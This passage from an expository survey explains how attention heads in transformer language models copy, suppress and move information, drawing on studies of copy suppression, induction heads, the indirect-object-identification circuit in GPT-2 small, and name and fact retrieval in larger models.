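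With this substitution, 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary were among the 10 tokens whose logits L10H7 lowered most when it attended to them. A large share of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "their". The result also held on real text, where a token that received more than 10% of the head's attention was among the 10 most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

The QK circuit fits this account too. McDougall and colleagues used each token's unembedding vector as the query, to imitate a state in which the model is predicting that token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the best-matching key belonged to the same token. The match was much weaker when they used the effective embedding for both the query and the key, which suggests that the head isn't simply matching similar vectors, even though GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding.

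To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything else from its output. From each attended position, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token there, and only if that token was among the 5% of tokens in the text that the model was predicting most strongly. They then calculated

share explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

D_kept is the average change in the model's predictions when only this part of the head's output remains, and D_removed is the change when mean ablation removes the head's entire direct effect. Both are KL divergences, which measure how far one set of probabilities is from another. The result was 76.9%.

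That figure depends on the measure. The same reduced head preserved 82% of L10H7's average effect on the loss, but only 45% when increases and decreases on individual tokens could not cancel out. The procedure also explained more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, though less than for L10H7. The procedure uses the head's actual attention weights. When McDougall and colleagues instead recalculated the attention using only the predictions present in the stream, the share explained was 25%, or 61% after adjustments that included counting related words.

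L10H7 often suppresses related words along with the attended one. In 42% of the cases where it attended strongly to a token, that token was among the 10 most suppressed but not the most suppressed. In 90% of these cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of the attended one, such as "prison" for "prisons".

An attention head that makes the token it attended to less likely transfers information without copying. It has to move information about which token that was, or it couldn't lower the right logit.

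Suppression also explains some of the compensation by later heads after ablation. When McDougall and colleagues removed three heads that copy the right name in the Mary-and-John task, L10H7 and a similar head in the next layer had less to suppress. This accounted for 39% of the compensation.

It is unclear why models develop such heads. Removing L10H7's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, so the head may prevent mistakes that carry a high loss. It may also correct earlier heads that copy too readily, or offset a tendency to repeat the current token, which can arise when the embedding and unembedding share a matrix. But McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices, so the shared matrix can't be the whole explanation.

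### What else the weights reveal

In a deep model, M describes what a head would do if each state held information about a single token. Real states hold more, and this matters even for L10H7. McDougall and colleagues took the tokens the head attended to most in texts where it was most useful, and kept only the part of its keys that lies along the effective embedding. The median attention to these tokens fell by 0.09, compared with an average of only 0.21 before the change.

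Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compare heads without assuming anything about the input. Each of a head's four weight matrices picks out a subspace of the stream, which is the set of directions that the matrix reads from or writes to. In GPT-2 small, each subspace has 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions. The projection kernel measures the overlap between two of them as

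PK = cos² θ₁ + cos² θ₂ + … + cos² θ₆₄

where the θs are the angles between their best-matching directions. Identical subspaces score 64, while random ones score about 64² / 768, or 5.3. If two subspaces share 10 directions exactly and are otherwise at right angles, they score 10.

Two heads that earlier research had put in the same class overlapped more than a randomly chosen other pair about 81% of the time, averaged over classes and types of weight. But so few of the 10,296 pairs were same-class pairs that most pairs with a high overlap still belonged to different classes. A large overlap is therefore a hint that two heads have the same function, and researchers need other evidence to identify that function.

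Yamagiwa and colleagues also listed the tokens whose unembedding vectors lie most nearly within the subspace each head writes to. For one head these were mainly words about politics, for another personal pronouns, and for a third punctuation marks such as "?" and "!". They note that it isn't obvious whether the politics head makes political words more likely. A copying head and a suppressing head could produce the same list, because the list depends on the length of each projection, which has no sign. They looked for the answer in the head's outputs on ordinary text but found no clear pattern.

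Yamagiwa and colleagues made their most useful discovery by combining weights with attention patterns. Head L4H7 reads directions that many earlier heads write to, and writes to directions that many later heads read. They therefore suspected that it reads the state at its own position and passes the result to later layers, and its attention pattern confirmed that it attends mostly to its own position. Even with a perfectly copying OV circuit, such a head would mainly reinforce the current token in place and transfer very little from other positions.

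### Copying tokens and copying meanings

The OV tests check whether a head directly raises the logit of the attended token. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy a whole word or name made of several tokens. They call these concept induction heads and distinguish them from token induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy the single token that followed it.

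Their prompts began with random tokens followed by a name or other term such as "waxwing", which a tokenizer might split into "w", "ax" and "wing". After a line break, the same random tokens appeared again, followed by "w". In a second version, they replaced everything before the line break with unrelated tokens, leaving nothing to copy. They then took one head's output at the last random token, just before the final "w", in the first version and patched it into the second. If this raised the probability of "ax" one position later, the head had probably brought information about the whole word, since predicting the next token at the patched position required only "w".

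The average rise over 1,024 such terms is the head's concept copying score. The token copying score uses random tokens instead of terms and measures the rise in the probability of the next token. The two scores were uncorrelated in one of the four models tested and negatively correlated in the other three, so different heads tend to do the two kinds of copying. With random tokens, the largest effects on the token after next were at least three times smaller than with real terms, which suggests that the concept copying heads were not just copying lists of tokens regardless of meaning.

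Single heads have very small concept scores. The highest in Llama-2-7b was 0.0011, about a tenth of a percentage point, and the second-highest was about ten times smaller. The test is demanding because the patched information can affect the prediction of "ax" only if a later head moves it to the position of "w".

The two kinds of head also attend to different places. When a model was about to repeat "windowpane", which the tokenizer had split into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attended to "window" and concept heads to "ane". Earlier work had found that models tend to collect information about a multi-token word at its last token. The diagonal of M fails as a test here because it measures whether attending to "ane" raises "ane", whereas the model needs "window" next.

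To see what the heads contribute together, Feucht and colleagues ranked them by each score and mean-ablated the highest-ranked ones. The model received a numbered list of 10 words and had to complete a second list with their translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. Each task had 1,024 prompts. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b.

| Task | Without the top token heads | Without the top concept heads |
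|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Accuracy drops |

The model could still copy English words after either ablation because it could copy them token by token or as whole words. With the top 32 token heads removed, out of 1,024 heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat, keeping the meaning and several distinctive phrases but dropping a clause and changing the word order. Llama-3-8b, given a short Python loop, wrote an equivalent program in a different form.

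Patching supports the view that concept heads carry meaning. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the top concept heads while Llama-2-7b was translating a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them into a run that was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then gave the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. The effect was strongest when they patched about 80 heads. In some language pairs, patching the heads that carry function vectors instead changed the output language and kept the meaning the same.

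A concept head copies content even when the model's answer contains none of the original tokens. The difference between what the head copies and what the model outputs is clearer in the antonym task. Removing concept heads lowers accuracy there too, presumably because the model needs the meaning of the original word to produce its opposite.

The division is less clear in other models. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also made the model worse at copying nonsense tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but they note that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models, and suggest that its two kinds of copying may not have fully separated. Some of the top concept heads in OLMo-2-7b had high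 token copying scores earlier in training, which fits this idea, though the pattern was less clear in Pythia.

### When copying heads form

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how much data a model needs before a copying head forms. Its "copy head" attends to the previous token and reproduces it. In the paper's task this is copying in the full sense, because the correct output at each position is the token before it. In a language model, a head that attends to the previous token may only pass that token's identity to a later head, as in circuits that contain induction heads. Such a head transfers information but need not raise the token's logit.

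The theory describes one head's attention pattern as a mixture of two simple patterns:

A = (1 − c) U + c S

U spreads attention evenly over all L positions, and S puts it all on the previous one. The head averages the whole sequence when c = 0 and copies perfectly when c = 1. Two pressures determine c. Before training, the pressure is towards c = 0, because even attention needs no special setting of the weights. The training examples push c towards 1, because S gives the right answers, and this pressure grows with the number of training sequences P.

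For softmax attention, the theory predicts that c jumps at a critical amount of data instead of rising steadily with P. The best solution switches between two candidate values of c, one near zero and one much larger. In the main experiment, the loss dropped abruptly at about 300 sequences. The prediction closely matched both networks trained in the usual way and networks sampled with a method designed to follow the theory's probabilities.

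Without softmax, the head learns in two stages. It first learns to attend evenly to everything, and then shifts gradually towards the previous token. The two designs also need different amounts of data as sequences get longer:

- with softmax, the critical P grows roughly as L ln² L
- without softmax, the P at which copying begins grows roughly as L^(3/2) V^(1/2), where V is the size of the vocabulary

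Increasing the sequence length from 100 to 1,000 tokens would therefore require about 22 times as much data with softmax and 32 times as much without it.

The jump occurs as the amount of data increases, not as training proceeds. Lavie and colleagues trained separate networks on datasets of different sizes and compared the results. The theory predicts which pattern dominates for a given dataset, so it cannot predict at which step of a single training run a copying head will appear. Other researchers have seen induction heads form abruptly while language models train. The theory suggests a possible reason for this but does not model the process.

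Lavie and colleagues conclude that copying under softmax begins without advance warning, but their formula predicts the threshold in this setting from the sequence length, the vocabulary size and the strength of regularisation. Predicting the threshold in a real language model is harder because nobody has such a formula for one.

Lavie and colleagues' network is much simpler than a language model. It has a single layer with no MLP and no causal mask, and the mathematics assumes a very wide stream and strong regularisation. The tokens are random and independent, so the network can't use grammar or word frequency to predict them. The researchers also give it the correct output at every position, whereas a language model has to learn to copy because copying helps predict the next token. They name a two-layer model with a causal mask as the next step, since adding the head that uses the copied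 token could change whether the onset is abrupt.

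## How heads and skip connections combine: induction and name-copying circuits

An attention head can use what a head in an earlier layer wrote, because skip connections keep the earlier head's output in the stream. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. Suppose that head 1 is in a lower layer than head 2. Let h_j be the vector that head 1 wrote at position j, and e_j everything else in the state there, so that head 2 reads e_j + h_j. If we write W_QK for W_Qᵀ W_K and leave out normalisation and the division by √d, the score that head 2 gives to position j when it works at position i is

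s_ij = e_iᵀ W_QK e_j + h_iᵀ W_QK e_j + e_iᵀ W_QK h_j + h_iᵀ W_QK h_j

The term h_iᵀ W_QK e_j is query composition, in which head 1's output at the current position affects head 2's query. The term e_iᵀ W_QK h_j is key composition, in which head 1's output at another position affects whether head 2 attends there. The last term combines the two. In value composition, head 2's OV circuit moves part of h_j from the attended position to position i. This does not affect the score.

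In a standard transformer, at least one MLP, and often many layers, lie between head 1 and head 2. Skip connections carry h_j past all of them, at the position where head 1 wrote it. For query composition, this is the position head 2 attends from. For key and value composition, it is a position head 2 reads from. Without skip connections, head 2 would receive only what the blocks in between had computed from h_j.

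### Virtual attention heads

Let z_k be the state that head 1 read at position k. The part of head 2's output at position i that came through head 1 is

Σ_k (A⁽²⁾A⁽¹⁾)_ik W_OV⁽²⁾ W_OV⁽¹⁾ z_k

where the numbers in brackets show which head a matrix belongs to. This is the formula for a single head, with A⁽²⁾A⁽¹⁾ as its attention pattern and W_OV⁽²⁾ W_OV⁽¹⁾ as its OV matrix. Each row of the combined pattern still sums to one. Elhage and colleagues call the combination a virtual attention head. If both heads give the previous token a weight of 0.9, the virtual head gives the token two places back a weight of 0.81. They often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, and suggest that virtual heads may already supply whatever that token is useful for.

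Query and key composition change head 2's scores rather than producing a combined head. Softmax turns these scores into weights on values that need not contain anything from head 1. With the patterns held fixed, doubling h_j doubles what a virtual head moves, but doubling h_j's effect on a score might change a weight a great deal, or hardly at all if the weight is already 0.99.

GPT-2 small has 144 real heads but 9,504 virtual heads, one for each pair of heads in different layers. Elhage and colleagues suggest that virtual heads suit small jobs, such as detecting whether a text is in the past tense, for which a whole 64-dimensional head would be wasteful. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) also count longer chains in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*. In each layer, information either passes unchanged through the skip connection or goes through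 the OV matrix of one of H heads. This gives (H + 1)^L possible products over L layers, or about 23 trillion in GPT-2 small.

### How an induction head works

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B and later A again. An induction head at the second A attends to the token after the first A, which is B, and makes the model more likely to predict B next. For example, if a novel has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", the head raises the probability of "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in models with two attention layers and no MLPs.

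| Where | What happens | Route |
|---|---|---|
| B, layer 1 | A previous-token head attends to A and adds a vector that marks B as preceded by A | Transfer |
| B, between the layers | B's state keeps both this vector and B's own embedding | Carried forward |
| Second A, between the layers | The state keeps A's embedding | Carried forward |
| Second A, layer 2 | The induction head's query, formed from A, matches the key at B, formed from the added vector | Neither: this sets the attention pattern |
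| Second A, layer 2 | The induction head moves B's identity here and raises the logit of B | Transfer, and copying |
| Second A, after layer 2 | The result reaches the unembedding | Carried forward |

The two heads combine through key composition, in which the previous-token head's vector contributes to the induction head's key. Without that vector, a query for A would match the first A, and the induction head would copy A instead of B.

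The induction circuit depends on the skip connection around layer 1, even though its two heads are in adjacent layers. The state at B must contain A's identity for the key and B's identity for the value, and the previous-token head supplies only A's identity. If layer 1 replaced the state instead of adding to it, the induction head could find B but could not copy it unless another head had written B's identity back.

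*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) explains how a different circuit can produce the same behaviour through query composition. A duplicate-token head at the second A attends to the first A and copies the first A's position into the stream. The induction head uses that position in its query to find the position one place later. Elhage and colleagues note that this circuit needs position information in the stream, which models that rotate queries and keys do not put there. When several circuits can solve the same task, the random starting weights may determine which one a model learns. Musat and colleagues found sharp boundaries between the starting weights that favour each circuit, though in a simplified setting with synthetic tasks.

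### Evidence from random tokens and from the weights

Repeated random tokens are a hard test of this account because a model can't predict them from grammar or word frequency. Elhage and colleagues gave their two-layer model a random sequence repeated three times. From the first repetition on, the induction heads attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence. GPT-2 small also has induction heads. The one Ji-An and colleagues examined most closely attended mainly to the beginning-of-text marker during the first copy of a random sequence, since there was nothing to match yet. During the second copy, it attended mainly to the token after the earlier occurrence.

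*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured how much attention heads give to this token in eight small open models. The highest-scoring head in each model scored between 0.869 and 0.978, while a random head would score about 0.011.

The weights also fit this account. An induction head needs an OV circuit that copies and a QK circuit that matches equal tokens after the previous-token head has shifted the keys by one place. Elhage and colleagues applied their eigenvalue test to both circuits and found that the induction heads had almost entirely positive eigenvalues in each. They had selected these heads partly for their strong key composition, but strong composition does not guarantee positive eigenvalues, so the test could have failed.

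A programming error in the original analysis made key composition with a single previous-token head look like the only significant composition in the model. The corrected calculation shows that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens, which could help them match longer stretches of text.

### Term-importance analysis

Elhage and colleagues also tested whether virtual heads matter in the two-layer model. No component computes a virtual head separately, so they could not simply switch one off. They instead ran the model several times:

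1. Run the model normally and save all the attention patterns.
2. Run it again with these patterns. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream instead. Only the direct path now reaches the logits.
3. Run it again with the same patterns, adding the outputs saved in the previous run and saving the new ones. The logits now also include paths through one head.
4. Repeat, which allows paths through one more head each time.

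The drop in loss from one run to the next measures what the longer paths add. Paths through two heads added little in this model, and second-layer heads provided most of the benefit from paths through a single head. Elhage and colleagues concluded that virtual heads were not a priority for understanding this model but might matter more in larger ones.

The method tests only value composition, because every run uses the original attention patterns. Even when all heads add zero to the stream, the induction heads still attend to the positions that the previous-token head helped select. A previous-token head can therefore contribute almost nothing by this measure, although the induction heads could not work without it.

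### Induction heads and in-context learning

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. They defined in-context learning as the improvement in a model's predictions over the course of a text, and measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. They defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, because analysing the weights is much harder in large models.

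"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports on 34 models studied during training. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats, usually after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. At 0.4 nats, the probability a model gives the correct token is, on geometric average, about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which cannot form them, showed no such jump. The change also made some predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

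A change to the architecture provided stronger evidence than timing alone. Olsson and colleagues replaced each key k_j with

g k_j + (1 − g) k_{j−1}

where g is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. This puts information about the previous token into the key without a previous-token head. In-context learning then appeared in one-layer models and began earlier in deeper ones.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reports experiments that removed single heads from small models. In those without MLPs, nearly all in-context learning came from induction heads. The paper has no such ablations for its full-scale models, so its case there rests mainly on correlation. It notes that models might learn to compose layers in general at the point in training when induction heads form, which would help induction heads and other mechanisms alike.

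In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested a different ability that researchers also call in-context learning. They gave each of 12 models (70 million to 7 billion parameters) ten worked examples of a task, such as pairs of inputs and answers, followed by a new input. They compared induction heads with function vector heads. A function vector head's average output on a task helps the model answer correctly even after the answers in the examples have been shuffled.

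Few heads ranked in the top 2% on both the induction and function vector measures. Seven models had no such heads, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. But heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other, so removing induction heads could also damage the function vector mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations while leaving the top function vector heads in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the effects of the two ablations widened with model size.

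On the loss difference, however, which is the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed in larger models. The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Induction heads help a model use earlier text, but large models seem to need them much less for learning a task from examples. Similarly, when Feucht and colleagues removed token induction heads from Llama-2-7b, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate.

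Induction may still matter for how models acquire this ability. Yin and Steinhardt found that some function vector heads were induction heads earlier in training, but found no cases of the reverse. They speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the function vector mechanism. Their main ablation also keeps any head that does both jobs, so it shows that large models can do without the other induction heads, but not that they can do without induction altogether.

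*Reading Without a Reader* gives another reason not to attribute in-context learning to induction heads alone. Removing the strongest induction head significantly reduced copying in OPT-125M and two small Pythia models, but had only weak or insignificant effects in the GPT-2 models. Removing the MLP in the same layer had a similar or larger effect. However, removing only one head may understate the importance of induction if other heads can also perform it.

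### A circuit for choosing between two names

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a longer circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification, the Mary-and-John task from earlier. One example prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". On 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference averaged 3.56. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, so a stricter test could give a lower score. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model.

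Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits with path patching and found 26 heads in seven classes. The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here "John".

| Class | Heads | Position | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | First "John" | Marks "went" as preceded by "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals the repetition and where the first "John" is |
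| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | "went" | Signals the same things |
| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | Second "John" | Makes name movers attend less to "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | Names | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | Mostly names | Takes over if the name movers are missing |

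The circuit uses all three forms of composition. The previous-token heads transfer information about "John" to "went", and the skip connections carry it forward to the keys of the induction heads. At the second "John", the induction and duplicate-token heads write information about the position of the first "John". The skip connections carry this forward to the S-inhibition heads, which read it through their values and transfer it to "to". There it enters the queries of the name movers, which attend to "Mary" more than to "John". They give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59 and copy the name into the output.

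The circuit uses the output of its induction heads as a pointer rather than as a prediction of the next token. Copying the token that followed the first "John" would make "went" more likely, which would not help after "gave a drink to". On random repeated tokens, however, two of these heads, L5H5 and L6H9, behave like ordinary induction heads. A head's function on one kind of text therefore does not show how the rest of the model uses it on another.

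### Where to look, and what to answer

S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from "John" by transferring the name itself or its position. To distinguish these two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. In some prompts, the position signal pointed to "Mary" instead of "John". In others, the name signal pointed to "Mary" or to a random name. The table shows the resulting logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

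| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing only the position signal lowered the difference by 4.54, enough to make the model prefer "John". Reversing only the name signal lowered it by 1.78. The two effects roughly add up, and Wang and colleagues fit all six results with

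logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 N

where P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and N is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed name signal. The average error is 7% of the original difference.

The position signal comes from the induction and duplicate-token heads. Changing the signal in their outputs produced a drop at least 88% as large as changing it in the S-inhibition heads did. When the replacement outputs came from prompts with a different repeated name in the same places, the drop was less than 8%. Adding text before the sentence also made almost no difference, so the signal probably encodes the distance between the two mentions of "John" rather than a fixed place in the text. Wang and colleagues did not work out exactly how the heads encode it.

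Most of the steps in this circuit thus determine where the name movers attend. Skip connections carry the identity of "Mary" forward in its own column until the name movers transfer it to the "to" column in layers 9 and 10. The 13 previous-token, duplicate-token, induction and S-inhibition heads mainly affect which name gets transferred. A researcher who traced only "Mary" through the model would find the name movers but miss these 13 heads.

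### Does the circuit account for the whole behaviour?

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit with three criteria. One of them, faithfulness, requires the circuit to perform about as well as the full model. To test this, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit, and of the circuit's heads at other positions, with its average on similar sentences containing three different names. The logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the original 3.56, which they describe as 87% of the model's performance.

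A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. If a model has two separate circuits that can each do the task, either one alone passes the test for faithfulness. When Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added the eight most influential of these heads to the circuit as backup name movers. They suspected that training with dropout had produced the backups, but McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in models trained without dropout.

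Completeness requires the circuit and the full model to stay similar when the same heads are removed from both. The two stayed similar when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But a search for the most damaging combinations found sets whose removal made the two differ by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One such set contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. These sets mixed several classes, and it was hard to tell from them what the circuit was missing.

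Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter once some other heads are removed. All 26 heads passed, but their effects ranged from about 1% of the original logit difference for one backup name mover to 37% for a duplicate-token head.

A smaller circuit without backup or negative name movers was also faithful, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's. It did worse than the 26-head circuit when random sets or whole classes of heads were removed, but both failed when a search looked for damaging combinations of heads to remove. High faithfulness is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found every component involved.

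The count of 26 heads also leaves out the MLPs, which stayed active throughout. Removing the first MLP reversed the model's preference between the names. Removing any other MLP alone did little, but removing all the others together also reversed the preference, giving a logit difference of −1.1. The heads move information between positions, but they depend on MLPs whose role Wang and colleagues did not analyse.

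In a 2023 comment on the paper by Elhage and colleagues, which he co-wrote, Chris Olah cautioned that the name circuit had been analysed only on a narrow range of inputs. All the prompts came from 15 templates and their variants with the first two names swapped. Patching against sentences with three names also missed the heads that Ferrando and Voita found active on almost every prompt.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to design prompts that the model would get wrong. The circuit relies on detecting repetition, so they repeated both names by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts and 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing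 the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a behavior that their analysis of the original prompts does not cover.

### The same heads on another task

Explaining one circuit reveals more about a model if other tasks use the same components. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) examined whether tasks share components in GPT-2 medium, a larger model with 24 layers. They found all the components of the name circuit there, with some differences. For example, the model's main negative name mover attends only to the repeated name and lowers that name's logit, which helps the model choose the right answer.

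Merullo and colleagues then used a task in which a prompt lists three objects with their colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. The two circuits together contain 32 heads, and 25 of them (78%) belong to both. In both circuits, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy an item from the text. In the name circuit, the repetition directs the copying heads away from the repeated name. In the colour circuit, three "content gatherer" heads collect information about the object in the question and direct the copying heads towards its colour. Blocking these three heads from reading the question reduced accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, close to chance among three colours. Blocking three random heads in the same layers made almost no difference.

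The S-inhibition heads were also active on the colour task, but they attended to all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads in the middle layers to make the circuit work as it does on names, and accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The copying heads responded as expected from the name circuit, which supports the view that this part of the circuit selects among items in a text whether they are names or colours.

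The measured overlap depends on the cutoff. Merullo and colleagues counted only the 2% of heads with the largest effects at each stage, and they say that there is no exact way to measure the overlap. Not all tasks share these components. GPT-2 small's circuit for completing a range of years with a later year has essentially no heads or functions in common with its name circuit.

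## Copying names and retrieving facts in larger models

GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, the models with the name and colour circuits, have fewer than 400 million parameters. Larger models contain small circuits too. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tested models with 51 million to 7 billion parameters and found that each relied on only three to six heads for induction. But searching head by head gets harder as models grow, because larger models tend to have more heads. Qwen3-8B, for example, has eight times as many as GPT-2 small. Researchers who study models with billions of parameters therefore often block or patch many heads at once to find out at what depth and between which positions information has to move.

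To repeat a name from the prompt, a model has to transfer it to the last position. Answering a factual question, such as who owns Beats Music, also requires retrieving the answer from the model's weights. If a prompt mentions several people, the model has to match each detail to the right person.

### Tracing a name through Qwen3-8B

He and colleagues tested the base version of Qwen3-8B on the names of 100 famous people. Half the names are a single token, such as "Einstein", and half are two tokens, such as "Emily Dickinson". Each of five prompt templates states the name and then asks for it. In one, the name is printed on a badge. In another, the model has to pick out the person's name from a list that also includes an apple, a mouse and a flute. The researchers distinguished answers with the exact name from those with another name for the same person, such as "Albert" for "Einstein".

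Their first intervention tests whether a window of layers is sufficient to transfer the name. It takes three runs:

1. Run the prompt up to the start of the window and save the state at the name's position.
2. Insert that state at the same position in a second run. Let the last position attend to it in the window's layers only, and save the state at the last position when the window ends.
3. Start a third run on a prompt with an unrelated token in place of the name. Insert the saved state at the last position, at the layer where the window ended, and let the model finish its answer.

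No other token can attend to the name's position in any of the runs. If the model still answers "Einstein", the last position must have picked up the name within the window.

The second intervention tests whether a transfer is necessary. The researchers block attention from one position to another in chosen layers of an ordinary run by setting those attention weights to zero after the softmax.

### Two groups of late layers

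Windows of 8, 10 or 12 layers produced the right person only when they were in the second half of the model. With 8-layer windows, success peaked around layer 20, collapsed around layer 24 and partly rose again towards the end. With 12-layer windows, success was highest near the end, where it came close to full recovery. A 12-layer window near the end starts after the layers around layer 20, so a separate group of layers near the end must also be able to transfer the name.

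The blocking experiments pointed to the same two groups. Cutting attention to the name in eight consecutive early layers caused few or no failures. Cuts just after the middle of the model and at the end did the most damage, while cuts around layer 24 did almost no harm in four of the five templates.

These results seem to conflict, because if the last 12 layers can retrieve the name on their own, blocking an earlier group should not matter. The difference may come from the prompts. The window experiments require that no other token attends to the name, so He and colleagues first discarded every example in which this restriction alone led to a wrong name or garbled text. That left four templates, with single-token names only, while the blocking experiments used all five templates. The late layers are therefore sufficient on prompts easy enough to pass this filter, where an answer counts as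 a success if it names the right person, even if the wording differs.

Early layers also contribute. In a further test, the last position could attend to the name's position outside the window too, although an unrelated token stood there. Success generally rose, especially for late windows, even though one would expect the unrelated token to compete with the name. He and colleagues conclude that early attention to a position helps later layers extract information from it, but they do not show how. The early layers might signal which position to attend to, much as the position signal does in GPT-2 small's name circuit.

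### Guiding attention and storing the name

In "Einstein is my friend", the words after "Einstein" can attend to the name, as the last position does. When He and colleagues blocked this attention from the later words but let the last position attend to everything, the model gave a different name for the same person almost half the time, such as "George" for "Orwell". They also counted "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien" as a different name, so some of these answers still contained the original. The others suggest that the model had kept the concept but lost the token. Feucht and colleagues found this distinction between attention heads.

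Two templates, the list of objects and the one about a friend, produced many answers that named the wrong person or nobody. The model once answered "Mouse" instead of "Nobel" when asked which item in the list was a person's name. In these two templates, the last position's attention to the name dropped sharply in the late layers, but it hardly dropped in the other three. When the researchers restored the original attention weights, almost all answers again referred to the right person, though not always by the exact name. The surrounding tokens had therefore affected the answers in these two templates by changing where the last position attended.

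They need very little access to the name to do this. In the two templates with the most failures, letting them attend to the name in only two layers substantially increased the number of exact answers. This worked with layers 5–6, 12–13 or 19–20, and the earliest pair helped most overall.

The surrounding tokens there usually pick up something other than the name itself. When the researchers blocked the last position from attending to the name but let the surrounding tokens attend to it, almost every answer was wrong. If those tokens had stored the name in a usable form, the last position could have read it from them.

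Apt descriptions seem to be an exception. Adding "a physicist" after "Einstein" substantially increased the number of correct answers under the same block, though most were still wrong. A description of someone else did not help, and "a human" barely did. He et al. infer that a description can store a name if it is true and closely associated with the person. They rule out guessing because "a physicist" could also mean Newton. But a model that guessed the most famous physicist would often say "Einstein", and would produce the same differences between descriptions. Running the prompts with the description but without the name would show how often the model guesses the right person.

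The results also come from tests of a single base model on the names of very well-known people. Qwen3-8B can turn "Orwell" into "George" only because it has learned who Orwell was. It could not fall back on such a concept for an invented name.

### Supplying a fact that is not in the prompt

Research on factual recall found a similar late transfer three years earlier. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". They used a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J, which has 6 billion, with about 1,200 prompts that each model answered correctly. Their account has three steps:

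1. Early MLPs add facts about the subject to the state at its last token, here the end of "Beats Music".
2. Attention heads transfer information about the relation, "is owned by", to the last position.
3. In higher layers, heads at the last position attend to the subject and extract the fact that fits the relation.

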